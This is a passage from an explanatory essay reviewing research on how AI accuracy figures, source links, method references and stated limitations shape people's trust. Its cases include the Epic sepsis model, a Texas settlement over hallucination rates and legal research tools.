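The main measure was how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants in switching before the feedback and 1.4% after it. For trust ratings, the share fell from about 5% to 0.8%. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference. Participants also seem to have distinguished only roughly between the accuracy figures, since nearly all the detectable differences before the feedback were between those who saw 90% or 95% and those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure.

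Participants may have been wrong to give up the stated figure so readily. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 80% or less on 20 events about one time in eight. The researchers had tested their models on 500 people. Anyone who believed that the 40 events were like that test should have added 16 correct answers out of 20 to 450 out of 500, and still expected the model to be right about 90% of the time. But the participants knew only that the test was "large", and they may have suspected that test results do not carry over to practice, which is often true of real tools.

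Two further experiments varied what participants observed. In one, with 757 people, the model had a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%. The stated figure still affected how often participants followed the model after they saw it get everything right, but not after they saw it score 55%. In the other, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and with this wider gap the stated figure had a detectable effect even after a score of 55%. Observed accuracy mattered at both stated levels. When Yin and colleagues looked at who changed their minds, people seemed to have compared the model's score with their own and trusted it more if it had scored higher than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

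Trust also increased with accuracy in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019). Participants trusted every version of a 97% accurate classifier more than any version of a 76% accurate one, and accuracy affected their trust more than whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

The lawyer will not get a feedback screen after 20 documents showing that the tool was right about 16 of them. She will learn of an error only if she reads the document and disagrees with the tool. The published 95% accuracy figure may therefore influence her for much longer than the stated figures influenced the crowd workers.

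The effect of disclosing a low accuracy figure is less clear. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. Trust generally fell as the stated accuracy fell, but people who read that the machine was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a choice between two answers, still trusted it more than people who saw no figure. This may be partly because people trust numbers as such. When the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency (something like five right in every ten), the 50% statement had almost no effect.

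This result may not be robust. In the speed-dating experiment, participants who saw an accuracy figure of 60% did not follow the model detectably more often than those who saw no figure. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later study of deception detection, found no significant rise in trust from guidelines and an accuracy statement. The comparison is part of the problem, because people who see no figure have to guess how accurate the model is, and a figure of 50% or 60% will raise or lower their trust depending on what they assumed.

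Still, the frequency result suggests a cheap improvement to the help page:

> We tested the assistant on 10,000 documents, of which 200 were relevant. It flagged 650, including 160 of the relevant ones, and missed the other 40.

The lawyer could read off both recall and precision without knowing either word. We can only guess whether she would then use the tool better, because the experiment on frequencies tested a much simpler restatement on a different task.

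People may also look at the wrong numbers. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and others in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Participants focused most on the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less on whether the training data was relevant. This suggests that an employment lawyer might be too impressed by a tool trained on a million documents from patent disputes.

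### Choosing between good and bad tools

In most of these experiments, participants had one model and decided how far to follow it. A buyer has to choose among several tools, some of which may be bad, when every supplier publishes flattering figures. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation on a small scale to test for the market for lemons that Arnold and colleagues feared when they proposed FactSheets.

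The researchers recruited 330 people online, each of whom made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants learned straight away whether each answer was correct and earned 30 coins if it was. The pool of systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

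The researchers varied the number of bad systems (three, six or nine out of ten) without telling participants what it was. They also varied what participants could find out:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they saw each system's accuracy in tests, which was about 90% or about 65%.
- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which was low for every bad system.

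The accuracy label was informative but imperfect. All good systems were labelled 90% accurate, but so were a third of the bad ones, which had done well in tests but failed in use. Every system labelled 65% accurate was bad.

The value of the label is easiest to see in the market with six bad systems. Without labels, the chance of picking a good system is 4 in 10. With labels, a participant can ignore the four systems marked 65%. Six are left, of which four are good. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

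> P(good | 90% label) = (0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = ⅔

A good system earns 27 coins per decision on average (90% of 30) and a bad one 4.5. From earlier studies of these tasks, the researchers assumed that people working alone are right 55% of the time and earn 16.5. The expected gain from delegating, compared with working alone, is therefore:

> Without labels: 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins
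>
> With labels: ⅔ × 27 + ⅓ × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3 coins

So in this market an average participant without labels should never delegate, and one with labels should always delegate to a system marked 90%.

Across the groups with and without labels, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They delegated less as the pool got worse, but the drop was much too small. The labels had no detectable effect on how much participants delegated, but they did change which systems participants chose. The table shows how often delegated decisions went to a bad system. The last column gives the share for someone who picks at random among the systems marked 90%.

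| Bad systems in the pool | No labels | Accuracy labels | Random pick among 90% labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

With six bad systems, participants used the label about as well as possible. Erlei and colleagues put the result 15 percentage points above the optimum, but apparently they calculated that optimum by dividing the two misleadingly labelled systems by all ten, although only six were worth considering. With nine bad systems, participants did worse than they could have with the label, and they would have done better not to delegate at all.

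Better choices increased participants' earnings. With labels, they earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions when three systems were bad and about 24 more when six were, which is roughly one more correct answer. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers tested full disclosure only in the market with nine bad systems, on 30 people. These participants could identify the one good system with certainty and nearly always chose it when they delegated. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which was still more than other participants delegated in the same market. A person with average ability would have done best to delegate everything, and the shortfall cost participants 147 coins on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Tedium may also have discouraged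 delegation, because participants had to hover over the systems to see the labels and find the one good system among ten, 30 times over.

The experiment is encouraging about accuracy figures for a head of litigation support comparing review tools, but its conditions were favorable. The labels accurately reported real test results, and participants knew how often a bad system had a good label. Nobody knows that rate for legal software, so the calculation above can't be done for it. The bad systems were also wrong 85% of the time on a choice between two answers, so reversing their answers would have made them right 85% of the time. Real tools differ by much less, and a label that distinguishes them would be less useful. Finally, participants could only delegate or not, whereas a lawyer can accept a tool's mark provisionally and check it.

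### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes the patient records software used by a large share of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

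The model's information sheet listed an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how common sepsis is or on the score the hospital chooses as its alert threshold. This makes it useful for comparing models, but a nurse cannot tell from it how many alerts will be false.

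In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis later in their stay, compared with the 7% expected if alerts were random.

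In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted, when a warning is of little use. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

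So the published figure may have been correct, but a doctor who relied on it would still have been misled. Michigan's result was also not simply bad luck. Other independent tests of the first version produced results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. The company reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a video call with two Epic employees as the source of those figures. The researchers tested the new version on about 227,000 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. For the comparison below,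 they set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Alerted patients who had sepsis (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures proved accurate, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But most alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. Similarly, the review tool's flags are less reliable when few documents are relevant. A doctor would have to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

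The table also leaves some patients out. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much a model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. They ran the second version of the model silently on about 198,000 encounters at a hospital group in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.94 under the one used for hospital quality reports. A supplier could honestly publish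 any of these figures. The definitions rank differently on another measure, a summary of precision and recall, which was best for the research definition.

The choice of patients matters just as much. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and it was presumably easy to tell that most did not. Among patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC by the research definition was only 0.75. The lawyer should likewise ask which documents were used to calculate the 95% on her help page, because almost any review tool would score well on a test set full of lunch invitations and newsletters.

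More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, despite the publication of its poor results, according to Epic's own count. The same count showed 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version.

### The Texas settlement over hallucination rates

Language models need a different kind of figure, because a summary can be mostly right and still contain one dangerous mistake. Suppliers often give a hallucination rate, which measures how often the model writes something incorrect or misleading. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

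The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. According to the press release, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, and the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals.

No court decided whether this was true. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal, reported in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company stood by its rate and objected that the press release raised the safety of its products, which the agreement did not mention. It also pointed out that the rate depended on classifying errors by severity, and that the industry had no standard way to classify errors in summaries of hospital patients.

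That last point was meant as a defence, but it also shows how little a hospital could learn from the advertisement. To interpret "less than 1 per 100,000", a reader has to know whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or single facts, since a summary may contain dozens of facts. The reader also has to know which errors count as severe. If a model leaves out an allergy, one reviewer may call that a severe hallucination, while another may call it an omission and not count it.

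Such a low rate is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs, someone has to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. Doctors could hardly check that many by hand, and if a second AI model does the checking, the figure's reliability depends on how well that model spots errors. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Even if the rate was right, up to 54 of those summaries could have contained a severe error, assuming the rate was per summary.

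The settlement deals mainly with the missing definitions. As set out in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), an account by a law firm, Pieces must for five years do the following whenever its marketing mentions a metric or benchmark for what its generative AI produces:

- state what the metric means, and
- describe the method it used to calculate it.

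Pieces must also document for its customers the kinds of data and models behind its products, the products' intended purpose, their known or reasonably knowable limitations, the risks to patients and staff, and the misuses that make errors or harm more likely. The disclosures must be "clear and conspicuous", which Rangel (2024) explains in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* as easy for an ordinary person to notice and understand. The company may not make misleading claims about accuracy or testing, and the state will check periodically that it complies.

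These terms would have improved Epic's information sheet. A doctor who read that "sepsis" meant a billing code, and that its onset meant the moment a colleague ordered antibiotics, would have had good reason to doubt the figure before anyone tested the model again. But according to WilmerHale, the settlement allows Pieces not to publish its definitions if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support its claims. An audit protects hospitals against a false figure, but much less against an accurate figure based on an unsuitable definition. An auditor who applied Epic's own definition of sepsis in 2018 might well have confirmed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

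## References and source links

The help page for the lawyer's review tool cites a 2025 conference paper. This is a *method reference*, a reference to a document about how the supplier built or tested the model. Many AI tools also show *source links*, which appear with a particular answer and point to documents that should support it. If the firm's research software answers a question about a filing deadline and links to a court rule, the lawyer can open the rule and see whether it sets that deadline. She can't use the conference paper to check a particular mark in this way.

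A source link belongs to one output, so it is closer to an output explanation than to a transparency disclosure. But suppliers advertise them as a general feature of their products, and nearly all experiments on references have tested source links. There is very little direct evidence about method references.

### Whether source links raise trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment, with 4,927 Americans chosen to resemble the adult population. Each participant read answers written by Google's AI search to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

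Everyone saw the same wording in the answers, but one group saw no references and another saw the clickable references that Google had supplied. References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. For comparison, trust was 0.21 points lower when the researchers displayed a low invented figure for how many users had found an answer helpful than when they displayed a high one.

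The main analysis makes the effect of references look more certain than it is, because it treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. When Li and Aral reshuffled the groups at random, chance alone produced differences as large as those observed about 3% of the time for trust and 4% for sharing, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. It was stronger among people without a college degree, which suggests that lawyers and doctors may respond less.

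The researchers then tested whether bad links reduced trust. For each participant, they picked three of seven questions at random and replaced one link in each of those answers. The replacement was a broken link for five of the seven questions and a working link to an irrelevant page for the other two. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a bad link than with good ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

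Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. Their design supports a narrower claim, because they replaced only one link per answer. Nobody saw an answer whose references were all invented, and a reader who tried a single link might have opened a valid one. The result for irrelevant links is also so imprecise that the true effect could be a fall in trust larger than the gain from references.

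Google's own answer about how governments fight inflation mistakenly included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still raised trust in this answer, and this was one of only three questions out of nine on which the increase was large enough to detect.

People shown references clicked about 0.3 more times per page, or roughly one extra click for every three answers. They also stayed about six seconds longer, which is hardly enough time to read a source. Most of the extra time came in the first three questions. Li and Aral checked whether a bad link in the first answer, when people were paying most attention, made them trust that answer or later ones less, and found no sign that it did.

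Another group saw coloured highlighting, with green where Google had found similar content online and orange where it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.16 points lower than with the plain answer. It was also 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours. The researchers say the highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no group saw green alone. They had put orange on claims they knew other web pages contradicted, so a careful reader ought to have trusted those answers less. A supplier that chose features by their trust scores would keep the links and drop the highlighting, although the highlighting gave people more information about which claims to doubt.

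### Whether checking is the opposite of trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer was at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. The citations were numbers that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over them. Some participants got addresses found by searching the web for the answer's text, while others got random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

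On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. These estimates imply that random citations raised trust by only 0.13 points. That gain is probably within the range of chance because individual ratings varied so widely, though the researchers state that even random citations increased trust.

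It is also odd that relevance made any difference, because participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. In the other 90%, they had no way to tell a relevant address from a random one. The random-citation answers that people checked averaged 7.55, which is far too high to explain the gap. The two groups had only 110 and 87 people, so one may have contained more generous raters. This possibility also weakens the comparison between citations and no citations, although Li and Aral's much larger experiment points in the same direction.

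The search engine found even the relevant web addresses after the chatbot had written its answer, so they were not the chatbot's sources. Nobody checked that the pages supported the answer.

Ding and colleagues interpret their results using an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier, that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, leaves the car and does not watch the repair. On this view, citations raise trust because they give people the chance to check, but actually checking shows distrust. The data fit the second claim, since people gave lower ratings to the answers they checked.

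This does not show that checking lowers trust. Participants decided for themselves when to check, and an answer that looked wrong could have led to both the check and the low rating, as the theory itself predicts. If finding a bad citation damaged trust in the chatbot, ratings should have fallen on later questions, but the researchers found no such fall. To measure the effect of checking, the researchers would have had to choose at random who checked. They would also have needed a better measure of checking, because moving the mouse over a number reveals only a web address.

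People who trust AI answers more do not always check them less. In Li and Aral's experiment, the group with references trusted the answers more and spent longer on them. Across all the groups that saw AI answers, people with more trust spent slightly less time on a page but clicked slightly more. Trust and checking may be even less closely related among professionals. A lawyer must verify the cases she cites in court, so she may check every link from a tool she trusts completely.

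### Links in legal research tools

Legal publishers have marketed AI research tools largely by promoting their links to sources. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected just over 200 legal questions, registered them publicly in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but cited no sources. The last column below leaves out incomplete answers because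 a lawyer can see that they are no use.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so retrieval probably did help. But the advertised claim was true only in the sense that the links generally led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations.

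Anyone who opened the link could easily find some of the errors. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision as support for the opposite of what the Court had held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches as good law and linked to the case that had overturned it.

A quick check would miss other errors. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, and the publisher's symbol next to the case was positive. The case described the old standard, so a lawyer who opened the link would have found text that supported the wrong answer. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

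The researchers also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the software removed citations to cases the database had flagged as bad law but left the sentences that relied on them. If so, users had no link to check for the claims most likely to be false.

The study measured only the tools, so it can't show whether the links made lawyers less careful. Its error rates are also out of date. Thomson Reuters disputed the results, citing lower rates in its internal tests, and both publishers have since released newer products, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal technology site.

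The testing company Vals AI ran a later comparison in July 2025. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that three legal research tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. None of the three legal tools came from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, and the questions were different, so the scores do not show how much the earlier tools had improved. But they suggest that searching the open web can compete with searching a specialist database.

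The same article describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Students who used a legal tool with retrieval made about as many hallucination errors as those with no AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview model without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Because the two tools used different models, the trial can't isolate the effect of the sources. It also doesn't show whether the students opened them.

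Newer tools have not ended the problem of real citations attached to false statements. In April 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer tool. The cited authorities were real, but the briefs contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had relied on staff to supervise the AI's work. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows how a lawyer who confirmed only that each cited case existed could still mislead a court.

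### When sources help people catch errors

*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on correct ones. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and wrong answers. A review of controlled studies in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) suggests that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. These findings are compatible if people benefit from reading a source but trust an answer more simply because it cites one.

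Tools that cite sources should probably make the relevant passage easy to find. Ravi and Sindhgatta (2025), in *Exploring Trust and Transparency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Domain Experts*, tested this with 50 financial professionals. Their tool answered questions from financial reports and labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence. It could also open the report and highlight the passages behind the answer. Confidence levels alone did not significantly raise trust ratings (p = 0.080), but confidence levels with highlighting did (p = 0.0036). Highlighting also raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the answers.

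Ravi concludes that showing your work matters more than claiming confidence. That may be right, but one significant result and one non-significant result do not prove that two features differ. The ratings also measured participants' sense of understanding and trust, not whether they noticed wrong answers. Some comments suggest a more practical benefit. Fifteen of the 50 participants wanted control over the sources, for instance by limiting the tool to reports they already trusted. This would let them use their own knowledge of which analysts are reliable.

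*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether professionals catch errors. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each answer, they saw a retrieval tool's answer and passages from guidelines and textbooks. They had to judge whether each passage supported the tool's answer before deciding whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of that gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

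The table covers only the cases in which either the physician or the tool was initially right and the other was wrong.

| | Physician judged at least one source supportive | Physician judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Tool was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Tool was wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

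Physicians usually adopted the tool's answer when they saw support for it, which helped them when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. In 15 of 23 cases, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that seemed to have support.

Their judgements of the sources were still useful. On the questions that three physicians rated, the tool was right 93% of the time when most of them found support for its answer, and 66% of the time when most did not. So it made sense to give more weight to supported answers. But 7% of the supported answers were wrong, and in those cases a passage could be about the right disease or drug but lack the evidence that settled the question.

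These figures do not show that sources that seemed to support the tool's answer caused the physicians to switch. The physicians judged the passages after seeing the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously. The study had no group without sources, and only 48 decisions tested whether physicians would resist a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for an experiment that varies answer correctness and source quality separately.

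On the other hand, the conditions made checking unusually easy. Physicians had to judge every source before continuing, the tool highlighted the relevant sentences, and the researchers used only questions for which the software had rated its search results sufficient. Outside the study, a lawyer at her desk can ignore the links. If trained professionals abandoned correct answers under these conditions, requiring users to open each source will probably not be enough.

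How a lawyer should check an AI tool's answer depends on the kind of error. If the tool has misread a source, reading the source will reveal the mistake. If the source is outdated or concerns a different situation, it may support the wrong answer, and reading it will make that answer look more reliable. The lawyer then has to search elsewhere, for example for later decisions on the same point.

### References to a paper about the model

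One group in Li and Aral's experiment received something like a method reference. Before seeing the answers, these 812 people read a short text adapted from Google's account of its AI search, with a link to the full document. According to the text, the system was "able to significantly mitigate some of the known limitations of LLMs", such as hallucination. The text also listed misinterpreted sources, misstated facts and bias under a separate heading for disadvantages.

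On average, the text changed trust by −0.01 points and willingness to share by +0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. But both measures rose among people who had never used generative AI. Among people without a college degree, trust also rose somewhat, and willingness to share rose significantly. These subgroups contained roughly 125 and 285 of the 812 readers, and the researchers compared many subgroups, so the increases may not recur in another study. If they do, the text most influenced people who probably had the least experience to judge it by. The experiment could not separate the effect of the link from that of the text, or the effect of the praise from that of the warnings.

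The conference paper cited on the lawyer's help page might raise trust in people who never open it, as the links under Google's answers do. Academic publication may also impress professionals more than an ordinary web link would. Yin and colleagues described an experiment in which people choosing between prediction models paid particular attention to where the algorithm came from. But the paper's effect could be much weaker than that of a source link, because the link appears beside the claim a reader is judging, while the lawyer may see the help page only once. The average result for Google's text gives no reason to expect a large effect.

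The benefits of source links carry over even less well. A source can help a reader catch a wrong answer because it may contradict that answer, but a paper about the review tool can't contradict the tool's mark on a particular email. The paper can give details that the 95% accuracy figure leaves out, such as which documents the supplier used for the test, and it might report separate results for handwritten notes.

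She is unlikely to find that information in a whole technical paper, which someone choosing software for the firm is more likely to read. The paper is useful to that person only if it describes the version the firm is buying. The supplier may have replaced the model since 2025 and left the reference on the page. It could avoid misleading readers by naming the version the paper tested and linking directly to the results.

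Researchers could easily run an experiment on method references. They could show lawyers the same help page with no reference, a relevant paper or an irrelevant one, record who opened the paper, and then ask the lawyers to find the tool's mistakes in a set of documents.

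## Stated limitations and warnings

Calibrated trust requires the lawyer to trust some marks less than others, and the stated limitation is the only one of the four components on her help page that can lead her to do so.

Suppose 20 of the 200 documents in the earlier example are handwritten notes or spreadsheets, and these 20 account for 6 of the tool's 10 wrong marks.

| | Documents | Wrong marks | Error rate |
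|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten notes and spreadsheets | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Everything else | 180 | 4 | 2% |

If the lawyer reads those 20 documents carefully and accepts all the other marks, she can catch 6 of the 10 errors. If she knows only that the tool sometimes makes mistakes and picks 20 documents at random, she will catch one on average.

To use a limitation this way, she has to know which cases fail, how often they fail and how to recognise one. The help page covers only the first point properly. "May do less well" could mean that the tool gets 30% of handwritten notes wrong or 6%, and she would plan her Friday differently in each case. Recognition is easy here because anyone can see that a page is handwritten. It would be much harder if the stated weakness were emails that use code names, since she would have to read an email closely to find out whether it was one of them. A more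 useful version would be:

> In our tests, the assistant wrongly marked 30 of every 100 handwritten notes and spreadsheets, and 2 of every 100 other documents. We recommend reading handwritten notes and spreadsheets yourself.

There is some evidence, though not much, that stated limitations and warnings work. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) tabulated 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. Only one, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), tested descriptions of where a system tends to fail. The descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three domains. Blanchard and colleagues also note that even experts may struggle to identify where an AI system performs badly on their own, so they probably need the supplier to tell them.

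### A demonstration of limits in a skin-cancer tool

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether an introduction that shows a model's limits helps people calibrate their trust in it. They recruited 418 people in the UK, matched to the population by sex, age and region, to judge an AI system that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions.

Each participant saw pictures of 15 lesions. Each picture appeared beside a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score that reflected how closely the picture resembled the model's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy they thought it was and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus.

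Everyone learned the system's overall accuracy beforehand. The rest of the introduction came in five versions. The fullest version showed one confident and one unconfident prediction, then demonstrated that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the output for the same lesion. The table gives the average of the trust and trustworthiness ratings for each version.

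| Introduction | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71 |
| One of each, plus the demonstration of limits | 73 |

Only the last group differed reliably from the first, and only on these case-by-case ratings. On a general questionnaire about the system, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, such as how readily they trusted AI to begin with.

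Surprisingly, the people who had seen how easily the output could change trusted it more. Their higher trust wasn't necessarily a mistake. In all five groups, average trust was statistically indistinguishable from the share of correct predictions that participants encountered, so there was little average error for an introduction to correct. It is also doubtful that the demonstration caused the rise. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration, and that gap was only two points, well within the range of chance.

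The demonstration was also not much use as a statement of limits. Participants learned that small changes to a picture could affect the result, but not how often they did. They couldn't tell from one fixed picture whether a slight rotation would have changed the result. The lawyer would be in the same position if she read a warning on her help page that the tool sometimes marks a page differently when someone scans it again.

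### What the calibration measure captures

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a participant's rating and a benchmark of the system's performance. If a participant's trust averaged 70 and the system was right on 60% of the cases she saw, the distance was 10 points. They repeated the analysis with six benchmarks, including precision and recall.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of 15 cases, which differed in their mix of right and wrong predictions. On average across the benchmarks, the set a participant saw explained 31% of the variation in calibration for trust ratings and 33% for accuracy estimates. The introduction explained only about 3% more for each measure. Ventura and colleagues concluded that the predictions people encounter matter more than what they learn in advance.

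Part of this contrast comes from how calibration is calculated. A participant who always answers 70 is perfectly calibrated if 70% of her set is correct, and 20 points off if 50% is correct. The set would therefore explain a lot of the variation in calibration even if nobody had noticed any difference in quality. The gap is much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

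Another weakness is that the three ratings were highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so participants may have been giving a single judgement three times. If so, the study can't separate willingness to depend on the system from a guess about its accuracy. These can differ, since someone might sensibly refuse to depend on a melanoma test that is right 90% of the time, because a missed melanoma can kill. Separately, a person whose ratings average 70 on a set of predictions that is 70% correct looks well calibrated even if she rates the wrong predictions as highly as the right ones.

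Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is less surprising given that participants were never told the correct diagnoses, so they did not find out which predictions were wrong.

### Experience with and without feedback

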